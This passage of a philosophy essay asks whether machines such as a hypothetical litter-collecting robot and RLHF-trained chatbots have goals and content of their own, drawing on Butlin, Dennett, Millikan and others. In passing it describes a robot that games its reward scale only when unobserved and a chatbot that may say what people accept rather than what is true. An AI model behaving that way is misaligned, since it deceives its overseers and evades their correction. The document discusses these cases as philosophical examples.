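Butlin also denies that a language model has goals if it has learned only to predict the next word, because its outputs during that training don't affect its next input. Training on human feedback seems different. When a chatbot writes an answer, each word becomes part of the input for the next one, and the score comes at the end, so training can favour early words because of what they lead to. Chatbots produce their answers a piece at a time, which counts against the objection that the whole answer is really one output. If it were, training would resemble the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, and Butlin says that systems built to solve this problem aren't generally agents, because their choices don't change their situation. The objection is even weaker for models that learn by carrying out long tasks, in which each step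 changes what they face next. If feedback does give a chatbot a goal, the goal is presumably a high score from the reward model, and the chatbot that said the Great Wall is visible from the Moon would then have succeeded by its own standards.

### Did the engineers lend the robot its goal?

If the litter robot has a goal of its own, we can apply success semantics without relying on the engineers' desire. The robot's goal would give S and U, the state behind the robot's trick with the can, the same contents as the written reward would, so the robot would have been right about the pebble.

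However, Butlin makes a remark that could undo all this. In every real case, he says, the ability to learn is itself a trait that comes from natural selection or from design, so forms of learning have functions too. He takes this as a reason to be more confident that learning gives rise to genuine standards. But someone could use it to argue that the robot's standards belong to the engineers:

1. A machine's goal is whatever its learning process has the function of promoting.
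2. The robot's learning process has the function of promoting reward because the engineers chose it for that purpose.
3. So the robot has its goal partly because of the engineers' purposes.

Butlin's definition of an agent comes close to the first step, since it requires a learning process that "functions to promote a specific form of feedback." If the argument works, the robot's goal is derived constitutively and not only causally. But the argument may also prove more than its defenders expect. The engineers wanted the algorithm to promote reward only because they wanted litter gone. If their purposes fix the robot's goal, stopping at reward seems arbitrary, and the goal would instead be a clean beach, which would make the pebble a mistake after all.

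Animal breeding suggests a different conclusion. Farmers bred terriers to kill rats because they wanted to keep their grain safe. A terrier wants to catch rats but has no interest in the grain, so it is just as happy to catch one in an empty barn. If the breeders had instead wanted to win bets on rat-killing, but had mated the same dogs and kept the same puppies, the terriers would want exactly what they want now. So the breeders' aim helps explain why terriers want to catch rats, but it isn't part of that desire. By the same reasoning, the robots built for clean beaches and those built for ballast have the same goal.

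The terrier example casts doubt on the second step of the argument. On Butlin's account, a system has goals only if its learning process stores information about what follows what, and changes the system by rules that make greater reward more likely in most environments. We can find out whether an algorithm does this by studying it. The answer would be the same even if nobody had designed the algorithm, so we don't need the engineers' purposes to explain why the robot has its goal.

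A defender of borrowed goals could reply that breeders only adjust animals' existing wants, such as food, warmth and company, whereas the engineers supplied everything that moves the robot. That difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should matter. Cog's makers planned to build preferences into it, including one for keeping in view the face of whichever graduate student was acting as its mother. Dennett argued that our reasons for saying that things matter to Cog are exactly parallel to our reasons for saying that things matter to us. He also expected Cog to redesign itself so much that its makers would lose their usual authority to say what it was supposed to be doing.

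Another difference is that whatever makes catching a rat rewarding is inside the terrier, whereas the robot's reward is a rule in the engineers' code, which they can delete.

### Is a desire a way of learning?

Most philosophers think that to desire something is, roughly, to be disposed to do what you believe will bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a different theory, which Timothy Schroeder developed from a suggestion of Dretske's and which seems the most favourable to machines. On this theory, to desire $p$ is to use representations of $p$ to drive reward-based learning. Schroeder thus uses reinforcement to define desire itself, whereas Whyte had used it to work out what a given desire is for. Schroeder treats actions and pleasure as only the usual effects of desire.

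Neither of those effects seems essential. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it, can give no reason for it, and doesn't seem to want the radios on. As for pleasure, *Can machines have desires?* (Tan) describes an experiment in which heroin addicts had to press a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes to get morphine. They did so even for a dose so small they rated it worthless, but not for salt water. The tiny dose was apparently a reward that gave them no pleasure.

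Tan concludes that some machines can have desires, since the reward theory doesn't require a machine to be conscious or even able to move. The usual objection is that this makes the theory too permissive, because a creature could then count as desiring sunny days even if it didn't enjoy them, didn't mind clouds and wasn't moved to do anything about the weather.

The reward theory has the opposite problem with the litter robot. A rise in the scale's reading drove the robot's learning during training, although it isn't clear that the robot ever represented the rise, because the reading wasn't an input to its policy. Once the engineers unplug the scale and delete the reward function, nothing can drive its learning any more. The theory therefore implies that any desire the robot had would disappear just before it started work, whereas Butlin thinks it would still have its goal.

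Pober's revision of the theory could avoid this problem. A brain's reward system tracks both the reward it is receiving and the reward it expects. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder identify desires with states involved in tracking received reward, while Pober identifies them with expectations. Pober imagines Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and is sure that she will hate them. She tries some to be polite and loves them. On the original theory, she seems to have desired frog legs before the first bite, since her reward system was already set up to treat them as a reward. On Pober's version, she would come to desire them only when she had learned to expect something good from them.

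In the robot's update, this places desire in the value estimates $Q$ instead of the reward $R$. The robot still has those estimates when the scale is gone, so it could keep its desires.

But the estimates can be wrong. *Reward Function Design* points out that learners which plan ahead generally judge their plans by what they have learned to expect, not by the written reward, and that the two differ in circumstances unlike those of training. For instance, because there were so many drinks cans on the practice beach, the litter robot might have high estimates for anything shiny. It would then go after foil sweet wrappers, which earn no reward. On Butlin's account, it would be failing at its goal, but on Pober's, it would desire shiny things and be getting them, so S would be about shiny things. That desire would come from neither the engineers nor their rule, so if any goal belongs to the robot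 alone, it is probably this one.

### Where the first goal comes from

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) asks what corresponds to the reward function in people and other animals. One proposal is that our reward is the satisfaction of goals we have acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing our children flourish. He has two objections. First, we presumably acquire such goals by learning, but learning needs something to aim at. If acquired goals provide that aim, each one would need an earlier one. Second, the proposal gives the same role to very different things. The taste of sugar can immediately change what an animal expects, but a mathematician who wants to prove the Goldbach conjecture may work for decades without getting any such signal.

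The first objection doesn't show that the robot's goal is borrowed, because a goal can be unlearned without being someone else's. The robot can't have learned all its goals from earlier ones, and in its case the series starts with a rule that the engineers wrote. But a bird's goals also start with something it didn't learn, the tastes that natural selection gave it, and nobody concludes that the bird is pursuing natural selection's goals.

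The alternative is that reward consists of simple innate signals, such as those we get from rich food or injury. De Font-Reaulx thinks this can't be right either, because it would make love and science mere means to getting more of the signal, and the ideal life would consist of pressing a button that produced it. He thinks the signals are *evidence* about what he calls basic value, a quantity the mind estimates and tries to maximise. Signals from the retina help us judge how far away a tree is, but the judgement is about the tree, not the retina. Pressing the button would give us misleading evidence of value, much like an optical illusion.

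Engineers could try to build a robot like this, one that used the scale as evidence of how much they would like the result. The robots in the lava simulations were somewhat like this already, since they worked out what their designer might have wanted. For such a robot, the pebble would be a mistake by its own standards. Those standards wouldn't be borrowed merely because they were about the engineers, just as a waiter's desire to bring people what they ordered is his own even though it is about their wishes.

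Nobody designed the litter robot to treat reward as evidence. However, de Font-Reaulx argues that a learner that does so can use the ordinary update unchanged and, under standard assumptions, will still reach the right estimates if the signal is right on average. (It would go wrong if the signal were systematically misleading, as the scale is about pebbles.) So we can't tell from the update alone whether the robot's 0.45 for driving is an estimate of future reward or of something else that the reward is evidence for.

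## What follows if there is no line between original and derived content?

Dennett thinks that natural selection made us in much the same way as engineers make a robot, and that this undermines the distinction between original and derived content. He argues for this with a story about a robot and its sleeping owner, which he first told in *Evolution, error, and intentionality*. The fullest version is in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (Dennett 1995).

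Suppose a woman wants to be alive in 2401. She can sleep until then in a chamber that cools her body almost to absolute zero, but the chamber needs energy for four centuries. A fixed building near water and sunlight would be cheap, but it couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway there. So she builds a giant robot and goes to sleep inside it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, and deal with robots carrying other sleepers, some of which will try to exploit it. She can't foresee what it will meet, so she lets it set its own subsidiary goals, and some of these may be bad. Another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission.

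Many philosophers hold that an artifact can have only derived content. Dennett uses the story to draw out what this would imply:

1. The robot is an artifact, and its owner built it to protect her.
2. So whatever content its states have derives from her purposes, however far its projects drift from them.
3. Natural selection built us in much the same way, to preserve our genes.
4. So whatever content our states have is derived as well.

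One way to avoid the conclusion is to deny, as Dennett recommends, that all the robot's content derives from its owner. He thinks a robot that has run its own affairs for centuries could mean things as fully as we do, even though the project began with someone else's wish to see the future. In an earlier article with Haugeland, he said that our own content is derived, just as the content of books and maps is. On both views, the robot's content is of the same kind as its owner's.

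Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, recalls his surprise that philosophers dismissed the comparison as too radical. He replies that nobody disputes that bodies are products of a process that tracks the "interests" of genes. But most of his critics could accept this biology, because they object to what he infers from it about content.

### Four conclusions that are easy to confuse

Dennett's argument could have any of these conclusions:

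- People have no original content.
- People have only derived content.
- There is no distinction between original and derived content.
- Nothing has original content.

The claim that there is no line between original and derived content doesn't fit well with the claim that human content is derived. If there is no line, we can't say that human content falls on the derived side of it. And people could lack original content even if something else had it. Dennett calls our genes the "Unmeant Meaners", which makes it sound as if genes have original content.

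*The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* (2009), a blog post about whether a notebook can be part of someone's mind, quotes Haugeland's argument that something must have original content. Derived content is like the image in a photocopy, which must ultimately come from something that isn't a copy. The post's author suspects that Dennett doesn't really believe in derived content either, and thinks only that talk of content helps us describe real patterns.

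Fred Adams, who has defended the distinction with Ken Aizawa, commented under the post that Dennett confuses the causal sense of "derived" with the constitutive one. Natural selection caused the first mind to exist but had no thoughts of its own to pass on. If Adams is right, the robot story establishes none of the four conclusions. It shows at most that our content has a cause, as the daughter's beliefs about cormorants did.

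Adams's position also has a gap. Menary (2010) objects that Adams and Aizawa lack a naturalistic theory of what gives a state its underived content. Adams's comment cites the theories of Dretske and Fodor, and adds that a machine could have a mind if its symbols meant something to it because of how it had interacted with its surroundings. The survival robot has interacted with its surroundings for four centuries, so Adams seems to have no reason to deny that it has underived content. He and Dennett disagree much less about the robot than about people and natural selection.

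Another comment under the post quotes Haugeland's definition, which counts content as derived only if it comes from something else with the *same* content. The litter robot's engineers want a clean beach, while S is at most about a piece of litter in front of the camera. So, oddly, S could owe its content entirely to the engineers' desire and still not have derived content in Haugeland's sense. A definition that requires only dependence on other agents' minds avoids this result, but it doesn't make human content derived, because natural selection has no mind.

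Some philosophers who share Dennett's general outlook would keep the word "original" to mark different grades of mind. A thermostat has states we can describe as being about temperature, but it can't notice or correct its mistakes. A robot that checked its own conclusions and revised them would deserve a higher grade. Dennett could accept a ranking like this if it allowed for borderline cases and didn't put every machine at the bottom.

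### Does natural selection design minds as engineers design machines?

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, attacks the comparison on biological grounds. Human content can be derived in the way a computer's is only if natural selection helps explain why we have it. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that selection can't explain why creatures have the traits they have, because it only eliminates some creatures. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a useful trait. She survives and passes it on to her daughter, while the mother's brother, who lacks it, dies young. The daughter has the trait because her mother had the mutation and passed it on, not because her uncle died.

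Karen Neander replies that selection can explain traits when it works over many generations, with each change building on the ones before. Nanay has taken her side elsewhere, but here he argues that Dennett's argument depends on the outcome of an unresolved dispute. The litter robot doesn't raise the same problem, because reward changed the same network again and again rather than picking out one robot and scrapping the others. Reward therefore plainly helps to explain why the network contains S.

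Nanay's other objection applies even if Neander is right. His shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its colour "derived". He thinks derivation requires the designer's work to be *enough* to explain what the thing is for. If someone designed a corkscrew to open bottles, that is enough to explain why it is for opening them, even if it never opens one.

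The matching explanation for a heart would be that selection favoured earlier hearts because they pumped blood, so this heart is for pumping blood. This works only if the present heart belongs to the same type as the earlier ones. We can't define that type by the function of pumping blood, since function is what we are trying to explain. We can't define it by shape either, because a fish's heart is a single pump with one auricle, a mammal's has two separate ventricles, and a malformed heart is still a heart.

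Common descent looks more promising, but it seems to need function to explain which organs belong to the same type. An eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian have a common descent, yet a wing isn't a foreleg. We could count only *recent* ancestors, but then the amphibian's eye, which is just as ancient as its foreleg, wouldn't belong to the same type as the eagle's eye. The only relevant difference seems to be that eyes have kept their function and forelimbs have changed theirs.

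This would probably not trouble Dennett. He thinks it is a mistake to look for the exact point at which a new species or function begins, and he would expect the boundary between legs and wings to be vague too. The objection also counts against anyone else who explains biological functions by past selection.

Nanay's strict standard unexpectedly implies that some content in machines that learn is not derived. Nobody designed S, and the engineers' work is not enough to explain what it is for, because S also depended on the practice beach and the random numbers. If derived content requires a designer whose work is sufficient, S has no derived content. Nanay himself says his argument doesn't show that computers can't think, or even that their content differs from ours. He thinks it increasingly promising to deny that their content is derived at all, because some computers already acquire abilities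 that nobody built in.

### Assigning beliefs and desires together

Dennett has a positive view that doesn't depend on the comparison with natural selection. He is an interpretivist, meaning he thinks that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways we can best make sense of by ascribing them. Donald Davidson and David Lewis held related views.

Lewis asks us to imagine that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes and wants. The beliefs and desires we ascribe should give Karl good reasons for what he does and make sense for someone with his history. Davidson similarly held that we can't interpret speakers at all unless we take them to be mostly right. In Dennett's version, which he calls the *intentional stance*, we treat a system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly.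 If such predictions work well over a wide range of cases, the system has those beliefs and desires.

We have to assign the two together, because different beliefs can lead to the same action if we change the desires to match. Let $p$ be the probability that the litter robot gives to an object's being litter, $g$ the value it puts on binning litter, and $c$ the cost it puts on binning anything else. The value of gripping is then

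$$p\,g - (1-p)\,c.$$

One interpreter thinks the robot is fairly sure the object is litter and cares equally about collecting litter and avoiding mistakes. Another thinks the robot doubts the object is litter but cares far more about collecting litter than about avoiding mistakes.

| Interpretation | $p$ | $g$ | $c$ | Value of gripping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fairly sure, and equally concerned about both | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
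| doubtful, but desperate for litter | 0.2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Both interpreters expect the robot to grip and to care equally about gripping. To choose between them, we need to consider what the robot ought to believe. A rational robot that had worked on the beach with 100 objects would give a probability of 0.8 that something that sets off S is litter, because that is the share of litter among such things. The first interpretation is therefore better.

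### What pebbles and crisp packets are evidence for

That example presupposed that the robot is interested in litter. An interpretivist can't assume this just because the engineers are. They have to weigh "it believes there is litter and wants it gone" against "it believes there is something heavy and wants weight in the bin". Both explain why the robot grips a can, but one fits some of its other behaviour better than the other does.

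| What the robot does | If it wants litter gone | If it wants weight in the bin |
|---|---|---|
| grips a pebble | it mistakes the pebble for litter | it sees that the pebble is heavy |
| leaves a crisp packet | it fails to recognise litter | it sees that the packet is light |
| takes a can out of the bin and drops it back in | it has no reason to | it has no reason to, unless it wants the scale to rise again |

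On the beach with 100 objects, the robot made 13 mistakes under the litter interpretation and none under the weight interpretation. The litter interpretation would gain support if the robot also went for crisp packets, or if it turned a pebble over in front of the camera and then put it down. Repeatedly dropping the same can into the bin would count against both interpretations and suggest that the robot wants a higher reading on the scale.

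We can also interpret U, the state that makes the robot do this only when nobody is watching, without relying on the engineers' desire. The robot's behaviour makes sense if it wants the reading to rise, has learned that people stop the trick, and believes it is alone. When an engineer catches it from behind a dune, that belief is false.

The engineers' desire still matters as evidence. Suppose an inspector hears that the engineers wanted litter gone, and starts with a probability of 0.9 that litter is the better interpretation of their robot. She thinks that a robot that wanted litter gone would grip a given pebble by mistake one time in five, and that one that wanted weight would always grip it. If she then sees it grip three pebbles, and its mistakes would be independent, her probability for litter falls to

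$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2^3}{0.9 \times 0.2^3 + 0.1 \times 1^3} = \frac{0.0072}{0.1072} \approx 0.07.$$

Three pebbles are enough to outweigh what the engineers told her. If the engineers' desire *fixed* the content of S, no number of pebbles would be enough, and each one would be another mistake.

### The inventor as one more user

Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, reaches the same result through literary criticism. Critics have long argued that a poet's opinion of what a poem means doesn't settle the matter, and Dennett extends this to artifacts. An inventor may set out to build a new kind of alarm clock and produce something useful only as a paperweight. People buy old flat-irons to hold up their books, and someone might use an obsolete mainframe computer to moor a large boat. The inventor is "just another user", who usually knows more about the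 artifact than other people but has no final say.

Archaeologists often have to work out what an object was for without being able to ask its maker. The Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck, was almost certainly a model of the planets' movements. The evidence is that it would have been a good one, since its wheels turn at rates that match what astronomers of the time knew. By the same reasoning, if an object would have been bad at stoning cherries, that counts against the idea that it was for stoning cherries.

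The litter robot is mediocre at collecting litter but perfect at collecting things over 10 grams. If we treated it like the Greek gears, we would conclude that it is for collecting things above that weight. Someone could object that the engineers can tell us what they wanted the robot to do, while nobody can tell us this about the gears. But Dennett would reply that this tells us only what the engineers *hoped* the robot would do.

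Dennett wrote in 1990 that when a robot does something ambiguous, we can first ask what we, as its users, think it ought to have meant. If this doesn't help, we can ask its designers. But the robot's design may have changed in response to its surroundings in ways that they didn't foresee and can no longer identify. We may then understand its internal states better than they do, by looking at what it gains and loses in its current surroundings. This describes S rather well, since the engineers never knew how S worked.

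Dennett suggests that we start from what users think the robot ought to mean, but he says explicitly that a user is no more privileged than an author. On accounts that appeal to deployment functions, by contrast, users' desires would settle what S is for. For Dennett, a museum that buys the robot for shells can be wrong about what the robot is doing, just as its engineers can.

The identical robots that one team built for clean beaches and another for ballast therefore have the same content, as long as they behave alike in similar surroundings. The robot whose network came from a random-number generator has it too, as does the mimic that learned by copying another robot's actions. Dennett still treats history as a clue. When Dretske suggested that an artifact could acquire original content but not have it from the moment of its creation, Dennett answered that a record of learning is an important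 *symptom*. The machine's ability to respond flexibly to whatever it meets next matters more.

### Chatbots and quasi-beliefs

Interpretation is easier to apply to a chatbot than to the litter robot, because a chatbot does many more things. The chatbot that said the Great Wall is visible from the Moon may believe this and want to tell the truth, or it may know better and want to give answers people accept. Someone could test this by asking it to plan a photograph of the Wall from a base on the Moon, or to list common mistakes about astronomy. If it planned the photograph and left the Wall off the list, the simplest interpretation would be that it believes the claim. If it told an astronaut one thing and a quiz team another, a desire for approval would explain more.

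The chatbot's own account of its beliefs should not be treated as final. Dennett once umpired a baseball game and, at the crucial moment, signalled "out" with his thumb while shouting "safe". When the players asked which he had meant, he didn't know. He chose the shout because he had more practice at speaking than at signalling, and anyone else could have reasoned the same way.

Many people will feel that a chatbot could pass all such tests and still believe nothing. David Chalmers has introduced a more cautious term, *quasi-belief*. A system has a quasi-belief if we can make sense of its behaviour by interpreting it as having the corresponding belief, and *quasi-desires* work the same way. An interpretivist will say that quasi-beliefs are simply beliefs. Someone who thinks belief also requires consciousness can disagree and still use quasi-beliefs to predict what the chatbot will do.

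This is useful for research, but it leaves open whether the chatbot's content is its own. We ascribe a quasi-belief on the basis of the chatbot's behaviour, so it doesn't depend on what the company wanted. The quasi-belief that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon is already about the Wall and false, so anyone who thinks real belief needs a further ingredient has to explain what that ingredient contributes to content.

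### Millikan's map of Stockholm

Millikan shares Dennett's interest in natural selection but disagrees with him about whether interpretation or design comes first. She argues in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that we are entitled to interpret a thing as rational only because we assume something designed it to be rational.

Suppose you can see one corner of a sheet of paper, and the ink marks there look like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You would expect the rest of the sheet to look like the rest of Stockholm only if you thought somebody had drawn a map, not if you knew the ink had spilled. Similarly, a creature's rational behaviour so far gives us reason to expect more of it only if selection or learning has shaped the creature to behave that way, since otherwise its past behaviour would be a fluke.

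This is a good explanation of why our predictions work, and it applies to machines too. It matters a great deal whether training shaped a chatbot to keep its beliefs consistent or only to sound as if it does, because the two kinds of training will lead to different behavior in new situations. But an interpretivist can accept this. Even if we must know a thing's design before we can trust our predictions, they may still be about patterns in what it does. Somebody who knew the accidental robot's history would be astonished if it kept clearing beaches. But if it did so year after year, it is hard to see what its S would lack.

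Millikan also thinks that Dennett exaggerates how far interpretation leaves content open. Dennett follows W. V. Quine, who argued that we could translate a whole language in several incompatible ways, all fitting the evidence equally well. Because each belief depends on so many others, an interpreter who changes one attribution can compensate by changing others, as in the example with $p$, $g$ and $c$. Millikan replies that nothing like this is true of natural selection, which has no beliefs and makes no inferences. She argues that what selection favoured a trait for is a determinate historical fact, even if we lack the evidence to determine it.

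She allows for some vagueness. A peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting mates. The signal in a frog's eye that makes it flick out its tongue could be about a fly or about food, and there may be no principled way to decide which. But these problems don't spread to everything else the animal represents.

Millikan's distinction between evidence and fact is useful for the litter robot. An onlooker who sees the robot pick up only drinks cans can't tell whether S is about litter or weight, although the training records may contain an answer. But if the robot trained on the beach without pebbles, they don't. This indeterminacy is local, but it covers what the engineers want to know.

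### Where interpretation gives no answer

Dennett accepts this kind of indeterminacy, and thinks people are subject to it too. He tells a story, which he says may not be true, about a time when the people of Siam had seen only Siamese cats, which we can suppose they called "kats". When they first met cats of other breeds, they had to decide whether these were kats. Nothing anyone had said or thought need have settled whether the word meant *cat* or *Siamese cat*, because the question had never come up. Dennett concludes that there may have been no fact, even a hidden one, about which it meant.

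Some people will find this hard to believe about their own thoughts, since most of us seem to know what we mean. But the story doesn't imply that the Siamese had no idea what they were talking about, because "kat" clearly didn't mean *dog*. People also have many other beliefs and habits that help narrow down what they mean, while the litter robot has very few. An interpreter can be much more confident in attributing beliefs about litter to someone who sorts her recycling, reads the labels and complains about litter than to the robot.

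Another worry is that content will depend on who interprets the system. If the inspector thinks that S is about litter and a rival thinks that it is about weight, perhaps each is right from her own point of view. Adams and Aizawa also accuse Dennett of never dealing with the problem of a "lone thinker", who presumably has thoughts without anyone around to interpret them. The usual reply to both worries is that content depends on which interpretation *would* make the best sense of a system, whether or not anyone ever gives it. On this view, the lone thinker has beliefs, and the inspector can be wrong about S.

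Dennett has a fable that supports this reply. Some scientists study two boxes joined by a wire. One button on the first box makes a red light flash on the second, and another makes a green light flash. Each press sends a different string of ten thousand ones and zeros down the wire. If the scientists alter a string, an amber light usually comes on instead. They find an ordinary computer in each box and can trace every step, but they can't work out what the strings that turn on the red light have in common.

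The builders then arrive and explain that each of them spent years filling a computer with facts about the world, each using a different programming language. The first button makes the first computer send an English sentence it classes as true, and the other button makes it send one it classes as false. The second computer checks the sentence against its own store of facts. The regularity existed before anyone understood it, but the scientists couldn't state it until they considered what the strings were about.

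Dennett tells the story of the survival robot partly to answer the objection that its builders put all the content in. The story shows that an interpretation can capture something that a complete physical description would leave mysterious, and that not just any interpretation will do. Nothing about the litter robot is mysterious in this way, since anyone who knows that it grips things of 10 grams or more can predict what it will do without mentioning beliefs. Dennett thinks plants are like this, because we can explain everything they do by treating them as simple survival machines. By his standards, the litter robot is probably closer to a plant than to the survival robot, and it would have to do a lot more before it mattered much which beliefs we ascribed to it.

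Even so, the engineers will have to decide what to do when a robot from the beach without pebbles picks up its first piece of driftwood. On Dennett's view, there may be no fact yet about whether the robot has made a mistake. If they retrain it to leave wood alone, it will collect litter better, and later interpreters will have a reason to say that S is about litter. The engineers will then have influenced what S is about by changing what the robot does, which they could not have done just by wanting a clean beach.
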